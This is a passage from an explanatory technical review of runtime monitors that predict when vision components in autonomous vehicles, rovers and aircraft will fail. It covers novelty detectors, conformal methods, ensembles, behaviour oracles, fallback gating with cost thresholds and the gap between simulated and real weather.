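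The researchers chose the alarm threshold by fitting a gamma distribution, a curve for positive, unevenly spread values, to the errors from ordinary driving. In their example the curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error is 15/392, or 0.038. Only 1% of the distribution lies above about 0.065, so a threshold there should give false alarms on about 1% of ordinary images. SelfOracle averages the error over several frames before comparing it with the threshold, so one odd frame shouldn't stop the car.

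The researchers tested SelfOracle in a driving simulator with three neural networks that steer a car directly from camera images. The networks had learned to drive three tracks in ordinary conditions. The simulator then added rain, snow, fog and a day-night cycle, separately and in combination. SelfOracle had to warn more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

The table shows the results for the two best autoencoders and for DeepRoad's novelty check, which the researchers rebuilt from its published description.

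| Method and intended false-alarm rate | Crashes and departures anticipated | False alarms, normal driving | False alarms, changed conditions | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder, 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| Simple autoencoder, 5% | 72% | 5.2% | 10.6% | 30% |
| Variational autoencoder, 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |
| Simple autoencoder, 1% | 60% | 0.2% | 5.3% | 34% |
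| DeepRoad's check, 5% | 33% | 5.4% | 9.7% | 12% |

In Stocco and Calzana's table, the setting that anticipated 77% of crashes and departures gave false alarms in 4.6% of normal driving, and the stricter setting anticipated only 56% to 60%. Their summary pairs the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving, a combination the table doesn't support.

Their claim of a warning "up to 6 seconds in advance" also needs care. It comes from a separate test in which prediction quality declined only slightly as the warning time increased. The researchers suspect that the tracks helped, because the weather in the simulator worsened gradually. A cloud of dust from a passing truck would appear too suddenly to allow such an early warning.

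The results are still good for a method that had no examples of rain or crashes. It caught more than twice as many failures as DeepRoad's check, with similar numbers of false alarms. But in changed conditions, about seven in ten of its alarms were not followed by a crash or departure. The cars often drove well enough in weather that looked unfamiliar.

The published results don't separate night from rain or snow, which matters because reconstruction error depends on brightness. If an image and its reconstruction both become half as bright, the squared error falls to a quarter, so darkness could make an unfamiliar scene appear ordinary. The tests also involved steering, and a car can stay on the road in rain heavy enough to hide a pedestrian from an object detector.

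### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods set an alarm threshold by counting, so they don't need a gamma curve or any other assumption about the shape of the errors. Developers first run the novelty detector on *n* ordinary images that it hasn't learned from. For a new image, they calculate

*p* = (1 + number of those images with an error at least as large)/(*n* + 1).

Suppose four of 999 ordinary images have a reconstruction error at least as large as the new image's. Then *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. If the vehicle raises an alarm whenever *p* is 1% or less, it will give false alarms on at most 1% of new ordinary images on average, but only if those images come from the same source as the 999. The method doesn't limit how many failures the vehicle misses.

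Developers can also apply conformal prediction, which replaces the component's single answer with a set of labels large enough to contain the right one, for example, 95% of the time. For an unclear image, the set might be "pedestrian or cyclist". *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) describes conformal prediction and uncertainty wrappers as two ways to add statistical guarantees from outside a component. Both guarantees are based on labelled images. If those images contain no fog, the guarantees don't apply in fog, and conformal prediction may return small sets that leave out the right label.

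### Why confidence can stay high

An object detector already attaches a confidence score to each box, so using that score takes almost no extra work. Confidence can help predict errors. On the real bad-weather images in *Semantic Prism*, simple confidence ranked pixels by their risk of error nearly as well as a trained readout did.

A missed object, however, may have no confidence score to check. Suppose an image contains three workers and the detector finds two, with confidences of 0.95 and 0.92. The average confidence is high, and nothing in the output shows that there is a third worker. Detectors also discard boxes below a set confidence, so a low-confidence box around the third worker may never reach the vehicle's other software.

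A network that sorts images into categories can also be confidently wrong because of the way it calculates confidence. It gives each category *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ).

Suppose a network's raw scores for "car", "truck" and "bus" are 2, 1 and 0. The probability of "car" is then 67%. If an unusual image makes all the scores four times as large, the order of the categories stays the same but the probability of "car" rises to 98%. The probabilities must also add up to 100%, so the network has to divide that total among its known categories even when the image shows a deer.

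Training can encourage overconfidence too. The network in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) classified 99.7% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly, and training rewards near certainty on images that are almost always classified correctly. The network was right for 93.7% of the ordinary test images, but for only 37.9% of much brighter versions of them. Training had not taught it to lower its confidence on images of that kind.

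*Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes getting machine learning systems to recognise their own limits as an open research problem.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task, usually from different random starting points. When they disagree, at least one must be wrong, and they are more likely to disagree about images unlike their training images.

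A common measure of disagreement is

*I* = *H*(average *p*) − average *H*(*p*),

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose two networks judge whether there is a pedestrian. If one gives a probability of 1 and the other 0, *I* is 1 bit, its maximum. If both give 0.5, *I* is 0, because they agree that the image is unclear. Developers can thus distinguish a disagreement between networks from a doubt that they share.

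Agreement among the networks is weaker evidence of a correct result than it seems, because networks trained on the same clear-weather photographs may all miss the same worker in dust. If the dust hides the worker completely, all the networks may well detect nobody.

Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble may be a less useful measure when the networks are larger. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that disagreement can collapse when each member is itself an ensemble. If the answers of single networks vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the averages of groups of 25 independent networks vary by only 0.2/√25, or 0.04, so the groups differ much less than the networks within them. The paper also finds a similar collapse in wide single networks, including common image networks, possibly because a wide network behaves like an average of many smaller ones. Splitting such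 a network into varied smaller models restored some of the disagreement.

An ensemble of five detectors also needs about five times as much computation as one. A behaviour oracle adds only one network, which could be smaller than the detector.

### Novelty and failure are different things

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge monitors by whether they catch the component's errors, not by whether they recognise unfamiliar images. They use the term "model scope" for the set of inputs on which a component is right. This set can include unfamiliar images and exclude ordinary ones.

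It is also hard to say where novelty begins. In the brightness example, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4% at the first level of brightening, to 55.2% at the next and to 37.9% at the last. A developer could reasonably start calling the images unfamiliar at any of these levels. By contrast, once somebody has labelled an image, it is clear whether the component made an error.

To separate the idea of novelty detection from the faults of existing detectors, the researchers simulated a perfect detector, which flagged every image from the unfamiliar set and none from the ordinary set. They tested it with two types of network and 27 unfamiliar image sets. Even when the unfamiliar set contained new kinds of object, which the network could only get wrong, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on ordinary images. It did worse with altered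 images.

The brightness figures show how this happens. The next table, calculated from the published accuracies, gives the results of applying a perfect novelty detector to a mixture of ordinary and brightened images.

| Level of brightening | Network's accuracy | Share of alarms that are right | Errors caught if half the images are bright | Errors caught if 1% are bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
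| First | 80.4% | 20% | 76% | 3% |
| Second | 55.2% | 45% | 88% | 7% |
| Third | 37.9% | 62% | 91% | 9% |

At the first level, four in five alarms are false because the network still works. The last column shows that if unusual light is rare, most errors occur in ordinary light, where even a perfect novelty detector misses them. A test with equal numbers of ordinary and unusual images can therefore make a monitor look much more useful than it would be on the road.

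Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that how well a monitor recognised unfamiliar images was a poor predictor of how well it caught errors. A monitor usually treats all the component's training images as safe, although the component gets some of them wrong. When the researchers left those out, one monitor caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with the same precision. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) likewise judges a monitor by whether it rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones, however familiar the image.

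The best argument for novelty detectors is that they need no list of conditions. An autoencoder may raise an alarm for wet cement on the rover's lens, which Enlil's oracle has no category for.

This reply doesn't really contradict Guérin and colleagues, who test monitors that learn only from the component's training images and propose to score them differently. The practical disagreement is about how to treat an alarm. In Langford's experiments, treating every unfamiliar image as a likely failure would usually have been right for random rain and usually wrong for random lens flares. When nobody has tested a condition, there is no way to tell whether it is more like the rain or the lens flares, so stopping the vehicle may be sensible even if the alarm often turns out to be false.

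### A direct comparison on runway images

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three kinds of monitor on the same component, a detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The detector learned from 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of other runways. In 20.2% of the test images the detector made an error, meaning that it missed the runway, drew a false box or placed its box too inaccurately.

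The first monitor applied fixed rules, rejecting an image if the aircraft's position or angle was outside the range intended for landing. The rules couldn't include fog or rain because the dataset has no weather records. The novelty monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejected images with values that were extreme compared with those of the training images. The failure monitor checked whether the detector's internal signals for each box resembled those from correct detections.

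The researchers give their results as shares of all images. Converted into shares of wrong and correct results, they look like this:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Good images rejected | Share of rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition rules | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Novelty monitor | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Failure monitor | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

If a monitor rejected images at random, about 20% of its rejections would be right. The condition rules and the novelty monitor were only slightly better than that on these images. The failure monitor did better but still missed four in five errors.

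Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors but rejected 41% of the images. If they had rejected images independently of each other, they would have caught about 51% of the errors. Dario and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined gain is almost the sum of the separate gains.

In a second experiment, the researchers added fog, blur, noise and brightness to the test images. The next table shows three of the 15 alterations.

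| Alteration | Images with errors | Novelty monitor: errors caught | Novelty monitor: good images rejected | Failure monitor: errors caught | Failure monitor: good images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Moderate frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

In heavy fog, the novelty monitor caught nearly all the detector's errors because it rejected nearly every image. The detector was still right on 71% of the foggy images, so the monitor wrongly rejected two thirds of all the foggy images. The researchers consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare and they designed the system for clear weather, but the monitor would be useless to an operator who needed to land in fog.

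A novelty detector can also miss a condition absent from its training data. Frosted blur nearly doubled the number of errors, but apparently changed the four measured properties too little to trigger the monitor. A more elaborate detector might have detected it. The claim that novelty detectors need no list of conditions is therefore only partly true, since developers still have to choose properties that the unforeseen condition will change.

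The failure monitor did badly in heavy noise, where it rejected a larger share of the good images than of the bad ones. One likely reason is that it examines the signals behind each box, so it has nothing to examine when the detector misses the runway and draws no box. Enlil's oracle avoids this problem because it uses the image directly.

In real bad weather, the failure predictor of Zimmermann and colleagues kept only a small lead over novelty detectors.

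Dario and colleagues conclude that all three kinds of monitor reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems. None of their monitors was trained on measured failures in fog, so the experiment doesn't show whether a behaviour oracle would have distinguished the 71% of foggy images that the detector handled correctly from the rest.

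## How does a prediction decide whether the component is used?

A prediction that dust has degraded the detector protects the worker in front of the rover only if the rover acts on it in time. A gate is the rule that uses the prediction to decide whether to use, restrict or bypass the component. The fallback is what the system does when it restricts or bypasses the component, such as slowing down or stopping. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in machines that act in the physical world, treats these as separate steps because detecting a problem doesn't by itself prevent harm.

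### Goals that software can check

MoDALAS starts from a goal model, a diagram of what the rover has to achieve. The diagram divides the top goal, navigating the environment, into more specific goals and finally into requirements that a single part of the rover can meet, such as keeping a minimum distance from objects. A goal may require all of its subgoals or only one. Langford and colleagues draw the diagram in KAOS, an established notation for software requirements.

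KAOS also has "obstacles", events that threaten a goal, and each obstacle can have a further goal that resolves it. The rover's model has two obstacles for the detector. If the detector is "degraded", the rover must slow down and stay farther from objects. If it is "compromised", the rover must carry out a fail-safe procedure, such as halting.

To check these goals while the rover is driving, the software needs numbers. Each goal and obstacle therefore has a utility function,

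*u* = *f*(*v*),

where *v* is a list of measurements of the rover and its surroundings, and *u* lies between 0 and 1. In the basic version, *u* is 1 if the goal is met and 0 if it isn't. One distance goal, for example, scores 1 when the measured distance to objects is at least 0.8. The function for the first obstacle scores 1 when the behaviour oracle's category is "degraded". The software can thus handle a prediction about the detector in the same way as a reading from a wheel sensor.

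The software then combines all the functions into one logical expression. The part for a degraded detector amounts to this:

the detector is not "degraded", or (the speed limit is low and the minimum distance is large).

As long as the whole expression is true, the rover carries on as it is. If it becomes false, something has to change.

Developers also write an assurance case, which is a structured argument that the rover is safe. Every claim in it needs evidence. Tests and proofs provide evidence before the rover goes into service, and the goal model's checks provide more during operation.

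The checks can be wrong if their inputs are wrong. Developers have to link each name in the goal model to a property of the rover by hand, and a wrong link would make the software check the wrong thing. The model also has separate goals for planning a path with and without pedestrians nearby. The list of object types presumably comes from the detector, so if the detector misses a worker, the rover would plan its path as if nobody were there.

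### One prediction in a cloud of dust

A program called the adaptation manager checks the goals and changes the rover's settings. It works in a loop of four steps, monitor, analyse, plan and execute, which share a store of knowledge. This is a common design for software that adjusts itself while running. When the dump truck throws up its dust, the loop handles the prediction as follows:

1. In the monitoring step, the behaviour oracle takes the dusty camera image and returns "degraded". The software stores this category with its other readings, such as speed and battery level.
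2. The change of category starts the analysis. The obstacle now applies, but the speed limit and minimum distance still have their normal values, so the logical expression is false. The software looks for a tactic, a stored response with a precondition, a list of actions and a postcondition. It picks the "cautious mode", whose precondition matches the obstacle. If several tactics match, it takes the one with the highest priority.
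3. The tactic's actions are general enough to suit a robot with wheels or legs. The planning step translates them into settings for this rover, which are the maximum speed and the minimum obstacle distance in its path-planning program.
4. The execution step changes the settings, but only when it is safe to do so. Langford and colleagues give the example of not halting a rover during a high-speed turn.

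The rover then moves more slowly and keeps farther away from objects. When the dust clears, the oracle returns "little impact", and the same loop restores the previous settings.

The detector stays in use throughout, so the benefit depends on what the rover can still perceive. Slowing down helps even if the detector misses the worker at first, because the rover takes more images as it approaches. At 10 images a second, a rover moving at 2 metres a second takes 50 images over 10 metres, and at half that speed it takes 100. A larger minimum distance helps only with objects the rover has located. Its paired cameras and optional laser scanner might locate a worker the detector missed, although dust can affect them too.

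In the second scenario, the rover is driving around a parked vehicle when the sun's reflection in the windscreen blinds its cameras. The oracle returns "compromised", and the matching tactic sets the maximum speed to zero. When the flare disappears, the rover returns to its previous settings and drives on.

Stopping may prolong this problem. A moving rover might get clear of the reflection within seconds, but a stationary one has to wait for the sun or the clouds to move, because the scenario gives it no other way to escape the reflection. *Physical AI* notes that, in general, reaching a safe state doesn't complete the task. Before a machine continues, something has to check whether the task is still possible, and the machine may need help.

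Both scenarios demonstrate that a prediction can lead to the intended settings in a rover whose software has more than 30 separate processes, but Langford and colleagues don't report how many collisions the gate avoided, how often the rover stopped unnecessarily or how long it took to react. Since every change of category starts a new analysis, a rover at the edge of a dust cloud might keep speeding up and slowing down.

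A third scenario deals with goals that are too strict. The rover needs a friction reading of 2 and a tyre pressure of 221 kPa to be sure of braking well. Under a strict goal model, a friction reading of 1.9 and a tyre pressure slightly below 221 kPa would trigger a response such as alerting a supervisor, even though the difference may be sensor noise. Developers can instead use RELAX, a language for requirements that allow partial success. Friction then scores 0.8, because the score falls steadily from 1 at a reading of 2 to 0 at 1.5, and tyre pressure scores 0.95. Braking needs both, so it takes the lower score of 0.8, which is above the chosen threshold of 0.5. The example relaxes only these braking goals, not the detector's categories.

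### Another sensor or another detector

A vehicle that bypasses its camera-based detector can switch to a different sensor, such as radar, whose wavelengths pass through dust much better than light. A second camera with the same detector would be far less useful. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copies of a learned component share its design faults, while different algorithms or kinds of sensor have fewer failures in common. The replacement sensor will perform poorly in other conditions, so the gate must also check whether that sensor is working.

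The vehicle could also switch to a detector retrained for the condition. The last technical chapter of Langford's dissertation describes how the Anunnaki framework supports this on a small rover. Enki supplies conditions for training more robust versions of the detector, and Enlil's behaviour models predict when a detector is likely to be unreliable, for example in poor light. Each function runs as a small independent program.

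Langford objects to training a single detector for all conditions because developers would have to retrain and validate the whole network again whenever they added a condition. With separate programs, they can add a fog detector and leave the rest alone, though the new detector would need its own behaviour model.

### A simpler controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture is an older design for using a component that engineers can't fully trust. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally developed the architecture to test and update complex controllers on safety-critical machines.

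*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the safe controller doesn't have to do the same job as the one it replaces. The rover's safe controller could just brake in a straight line, and a controller that simple is much easier to verify than a neural network.

The US Air Force has used a similar automatic override on its F-16 fighter aircraft since 2014. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control from the pilot, levels the wings and pulls up hard. According to Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible (use of) AI*, it had saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft by the time they wrote.

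The F-16 system's success doesn't transfer directly to the rover. That system reacts to the aircraft's position, orientation and speed relative to the terrain, so it doesn't have to predict whether a learned component will fail. A rover could likewise brake whenever a worker comes within two metres, but it would first have to detect the worker. If the override gets that distance from the detector, it fails when the detector does. A behaviour model avoids this problem because it doesn't need the detector's output.

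The behaviour model uses the same camera as the detector. *Physical AI* warns that a fault in shared sensing can defeat both the check and the fallback. Wet cement on the lens, for example, could hide a worker from the detector and also lead the behaviour model to return "little impact".

Some systems take no action when they don't trust the component's output. *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated underwater vehicle with six thrusters. A neural network identifies a failing thruster, and a separate monitor calculates how far to trust the result. If trust is high enough, the vehicle redistributes the work among its thrusters. Otherwise, it leaves the controls unchanged. Developers can adjust both the acceptable risk of a wrong result and the share of results that the vehicle should accept. A stricter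 setting prevents needless changes but leaves more real faults uncorrected.

### When a fallback is worth its cost

Suppose the component has a probability *p* of failing under present conditions. A failure costs *F*, which includes injuries and damage, and the fallback costs *B*, which includes delay and any new danger it creates. If the vehicle uses the component, the expected cost is *pF*. If it uses a fallback that always works, the cost is *B*. It should therefore bypass the component when

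*pF* > *B*, or *p* > *B*/*F*.

If a failure is 100 times as bad as a stop, the threshold is a 1% chance of failure. The vehicle should then stop even when the component has a 95% chance of working.

A fallback such as slowing down prevents only some of the harm. In an invented case, a failure at normal speed costs 100. Slowing down costs 1 and reduces the cost of a failure to 40, while stopping costs 10 and prevents all the harm. The expected costs are:

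| Response | Expected cost | Cheapest when *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100*p* | below 1.7% |
| Slow down | 1 + 40*p* | between 1.7% and 22.5% |
| Stop | 10 | above 22.5% |

The rover has the same three responses, but its thresholds depend on the fall in recall, not on the consequences of each response. A rule that weighs those consequences needs the total chance of failure, including in clear weather, and the chance that somebody is in the way. The same amount of dust could justify stopping on a busy site but carrying on across an empty one.

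Enlil's network gives a probability for each category, but MoDALAS passes only the most probable category to the goal model. If the network gives "little impact" a probability of 51% and "compromised" 49%, the rover drives on at full speed. A rule that weighs how harmful each possible error would be could use the discarded probabilities.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose a vehicle's detector fails in 2% of camera frames. Its behaviour model catches 90% of these failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other frames. In 10,000 frames, the results would be:

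| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector fails | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Detector works | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Of the 670 alarms, 180 are true, or about 27%. The false-alarm rate is low, but most alarms are false because the detector works in 49 times as many frames as it fails in. If it failed in only 0.2% of frames, about 3% of the alarms would be true.

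A false-alarm rate of 5% is also optimistic. Langford's best oracles, those for raindrops, had a rate of 12%, and at that rate only 13% of the alarms would be true.

Even so, it can make sense to act on alarms that are usually false. An alarm raises the chance of failure from 2% to 27%, so the fallback is worthwhile if a failure is at least 3.7 times as bad as using the fallback. Without an alarm, the chance of failure is 20/9,330, or about 0.2%, so the detector is worth using if a failure is less than about 470 times as bad as using the fallback. If the ratio is below 3.7, the vehicle should ignore the alarms, and if it is above about 470, the vehicle should never use the detector.

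For example, suppose each frame handled by the fallback carries a penalty of 1 and each failure carries a penalty of 100. Over 10,000 frames, the total penalty is 20,000 if the system always uses the detector and 10,000 if it always uses the fallback. If the system follows the gate, the total is 2,670, with 670 from fallback frames and 2,000 from the 20 missed failures.

### Waiting for several alarms in a row

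A vehicle can reduce false alarms by acting only after several consecutive frames trigger an alarm. If each frame has a 5% chance of a false alarm and errors in different frames are independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. At 10 frames a second in good conditions, the vehicle would have about 1,800 false alarms an hour if it acted on single frames, but about four if it waited for three in a row.

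Waiting also delays the response to a real failure. If each failing frame has a probability *q* of triggering an alarm, the average number of frames until *k* alarms have occurred in a row is

(1 − *q*ᵏ) / ((1 − *q*)*q*ᵏ).

With *q* at 0.9, this is 1.1 frames for one alarm, 3.7 for three and 18.7 for ten.

The acceptable delay depends on the vehicle. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) consider a car approaching a stopped one. The car's software keeps tracking the stopped car through a few missed detections but loses it after nine in a row. They calculate that five more misses lead to a crash. At the 40 km/h and 10 frames a second used in their safety argument, those 14 frames last 1.4 seconds, and the car travels about 16 metres. If the misses begin when the car enters fog, a gate that needs three alarms in a row will usually react in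 time, but one that needs ten will on average react too late.

The reduction in false alarms is probably smaller than calculated, because errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent. A harmless smear on the lens that triggers a false alarm in one frame is likely to do so in the next two as well. If all three frames always agreed, waiting would remove no false alarms and would add two frames of delay.

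A graded response avoids part of this trade-off. The vehicle can slow down after the first alarm, since slowing down by mistake does little harm, and stop only after several alarms. It can also wait for a longer run of good frames before speeding up again, which would prevent a rover at the edge of a dust cloud from constantly changing speed.

### When stopping is dangerous

The threshold rule works only if *B* includes the danger of the fallback, so *B* has to change with the situation, just as *p* does. A rover that stops on an empty site loses a little time, but a car that stops in the fast lane in fog may be hit from behind. If that risk makes stopping half as bad as a failure, the car should stop only when the chance of failure exceeds 50%.

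For an aircraft, rejecting a good option can be as serious as accepting a bad one. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) tested a monitor for a drone that can no longer determine its position and must land in a city. A neural network labels each part of a camera image as road, building, vegetation and so on, then proposes landing areas that avoid roads and buildings. The monitor re-examines each area at higher resolution and rejects any that appears to contain a road or building. If no area remains, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

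The researchers used 420 images, consisting of 70 originals and versions of them altered by effects such as fog and motion blur. Measured only by how well it rejected unsafe areas, the monitor removed about 80% of the hazard. When the researchers compared where the drone would land with and without the monitor, it removed only about a third, because it sometimes rejected a safe area when no other was available. On some images, the drone was worse off with the monitor.

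### Scoring a gate

Guerin and colleagues propose three measures of a gate's worth. In their simplest form, these are shares of all test images:

- Safety gain is the share that the component gets wrong and the gate rejects.
- Residual hazard is the share that the component gets wrong and the gate accepts.
- Availability cost is the share that the component gets right and the gate rejects.

In the invented example of 10,000 frames, the safety gain is 1.8%, the residual hazard is 0.2% and the availability cost is 4.9%. The safety gain and the residual hazard always add up to the component's error rate without the gate.

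With *S*, *R* and *A* for the three measures, the threshold rule shows when a gate is worth having. The failures it prevents must outweigh all its fallbacks, so *SF* must exceed (*S* + *A*)*B*. The component must also be worth using on the images that the gate accepts, so *RF* must be less than (1 − *S* − *A*)*B*. Together, these give

(*S* + *A*)/*S* < *F*/*B* < (1 − *S* − *A*)/*R*.

For the runway monitors that Dario and colleagues tested, these limits are close together. On ordinary test images, all three monitors together had a safety gain of 0.097, a residual hazard of 0.105 and an availability cost of 0.311. They are worth using only if a failure is between 4.2 and 5.6 times as bad as a fallback. If a failure is worse than that, it would be better not to use the detector at all. However, this calculation treats each image as a separate decision, and an aircraft that combines several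 images before acting could tolerate more errors in each.

Salvi and colleagues used the same measures on driving images from BDD100K. They trained several monitors to predict a detector's misses from the weather, type of road, time of day and image quality. Their own monitor uses fuzzy rules, which people can read. They object that a behaviour oracle is another neural network whose decisions people can't interpret, although Enlil's oracle partly avoids this problem by outputting the perceived context.

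The table gives their results for images with any missed object, and for those in which the detector missed a stopped car ahead:

| Monitor | Safety gain, any miss | Availability cost, any miss | Safety gain, stopped car | Availability cost, stopped car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.2% | 23.6% | 0.15% | 43.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 18.5% | 20.8% | 0.22% | 39.1% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 20.6% | 0.11% | 39.6% |
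| Neural network | 3.3% | 5.0% | 0.48% | 76.9% |
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8% | 1.4% | 0.00% | 3.2% |

Naive Bayes, a simple statistical method, and the decision tree did about as well as random guessing. The fuzzy monitor rarely rejected a good image, but it caught none of the stopped cars that the detector missed. Salvi and colleagues nevertheless claim that it increased safety more than the others. They attribute its low safety gain to having already excluded conditions in which the detector was unreliable, which left little to improve. But the detector still missed at least one object in 40% or more of the remaining images.

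The neural network did little better on stopped cars than random rejection would have. The percentages correspond to only about 13 missed cars, of which it caught 11. It rejected 77% of all the images, and random rejection at the same rate would have caught 10.

Small differences between the monitors in the table are not reliable. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same error rate for every monitor tested on the same images, but for "any miss" the sums range from 40% to 47%.

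### From wrong images to accidents

It is hard to convert a detector's error rate on images into an accident rate. In their safety argument, Salvi and colleagues assume that the car meets a stopped car every 500 metres, that the detector misses it 23% of the time and that every miss causes a crash. At 40 km/h, this implies about 18 crashes an hour. If a crash instead requires 14 misses in a row and the misses are independent, the chance of a crash at each stopped car falls from 23% to about one in a billion. Neither figure is believable, because a single miss does not always cause a crash and misses in fog will tend to occur in succession.

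Researchers can answer the question more directly in a simulator. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes when its detector finds a pedestrian in its path. In each of 53 runs, they had a pedestrian step out from between parked cars and altered the camera image with rain, smoke, sun flare or another disturbance. Their monitor stopped the car if the contrast dropped too low or if the detector's boxes changed implausibly from one frame to the next.

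| What the measures count | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and right frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

In a frame-by-frame count, the monitor caught three quarters of the detector's errors and rarely interfered. But it prevented only half of the accidents, about four out of eight, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 16% to 84%. It also cut driving time by 80%. The simulated car never restarts after an emergency stop, so a single false alarm early in a run loses the rest of the run. A car that could drive on would lose much less time. The simulated car also stops instantly, which makes late alarms look more useful than they would be on a road.

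*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends replaying the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then counting the accidents it prevented and the times it intervened unnecessarily. MoDALAS would suit such a test because the rover already has a simulated version. Researchers could send the simulated rover past the same worker in the same dust hundreds of times, with the behaviour oracle switched on in half of the runs.

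## Do the predictions hold in real weather and on real roads?

Almost all the evidence for behaviour oracles comes from simulated weather that software added to photographs. Langford concedes that results on synthetic data may not apply directly to the real world, and recommends Enlil where the difference between simulated and real conditions (the "reality gap") is insignificant. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because developers can only learn the size of the gap by testing the detector in real rain, and they simulated rain because they had too few real examples. A full-scale MoDALAS trial would have provided at least some evidence from real dust, but Covid-19 restrictions ruled it out.

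### How simulation affects the oracle

An Enlil oracle learns from simulated pictures what rain looks like, and from simulated tests how much each kind of rain degrades the detector's performance. Either lesson can be wrong while the other is right. The oracle may not recognise real rain because the streaks look different from the drawn ones. Or it may recognise the rain and still return the wrong category, because real rain also darkens the road and causes spray behind lorries, which the drawn streaks do not.

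Langford's only check on real weather used two Waymo photographs with raindrops on the lens. The oracle located the drop in both and returned "expected misdetection", which is encouraging but very little evidence that recognition works in real weather. Neither photograph was used as an example of a harmless drop, so an oracle that warned about every drop would have done equally well. An oracle that handled only one real drop in four correctly would still pass both tests 6% of the time. Langford also doesn't report how many objects the detector missed behind the two drops, so the check doesn't test the predicted damage.

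Langford designed the simulated conditions to look like real ones, but images that look alike to a person may affect a network differently. A simulated drop may have a slightly too sharp edge that a person overlooks but that interferes with the detector, or it may lack a reflection that would have interfered more.

Developers can measure the difference between real and simulated raindrops fairly easily. Langford shows photographs taken through a dry lens, photographs taken with real drops on the lens, and the dry photographs with simulated drops added. Running the detector on all three sets would show whether real and simulated drops cause the same loss of recall. Fog is harder to test this way because developers can't photograph the same traffic with and without it.

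### Does the order of conditions carry over?

A simulation could overstate every loss in performance and still rank the conditions correctly. In the following invented example, each simulated condition causes twice the loss of the real one.

| Condition | Fall in recall, simulated | Fall in recall, real | Category from simulation | Correct category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rain | 4 points | 2 points | Little impact | Little impact |
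| Heavy rain | 12 points | 6 points | Compromised | Degraded |
| Dense fog | 18 points | 9 points | Compromised | Degraded |

The predictions put the conditions in the right order, which is enough for a developer deciding which to test first. The rover needs more than the order, because with these predictions it would stop in heavy rain when it only needed to slow down. If the simulated weather were half as harmful as real weather, the rover would instead drive too fast.

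Developers can correct such errors if the order holds. Suppose the real loss is an increasing function *h* of the simulated one:

δ_real = *h*(δ_sim).

In the example, *h* halves the simulated loss, so the developers would move the thresholds for simulated weather from 5 and 10 points to 10 and 20. To estimate *h*, they need real measurements in only a few conditions, which takes much less data than a training set. Each measurement still needs about 250 labelled people to estimate a recall near 80% to within five points. If the order doesn't hold, changing the thresholds won't help, because two conditions with the same simulated loss can have very different real losses.

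In Langford's random samples of simulated weather, rain led to a predicted misdetection more often than fog did. But on the real BDD100K images analysed in *CUBICS*, recall fell much further in fog than in rain. This comparison is rough because the figures come from two separate sources.

| Source | Measure | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, simulated | Share of contexts with a misdetection category | 95% | 77% |
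| Waymo, simulated | Share of contexts with a misdetection category | 91% | 89% |
| BDD100K, real | Fall in recall from clear daytime | 7 points, at night | 42 points, at dawn or dusk |

The order is reversed, but this is weak evidence against the simulation. The detectors and measures differ. The real foggy images contain only 22 people, and the light differs as well as the weather. The simulated shares also depend on how much light rain and thin fog the developers allowed. A fair test would use one detector and match each simulated condition to a measured real one, for example by visibility in metres.

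Other predictors have been tested in real bad weather, with mixed results. The failure predictor of Zimmermann and colleagues lost most of its advantage over novelty detectors there, while the readout in *Semantic Prism* still ranked pixel errors well. Neither was trained on Enlil's simulated weather, so these results don't measure the reality gap for a behaviour oracle.

### When both models use the same camera

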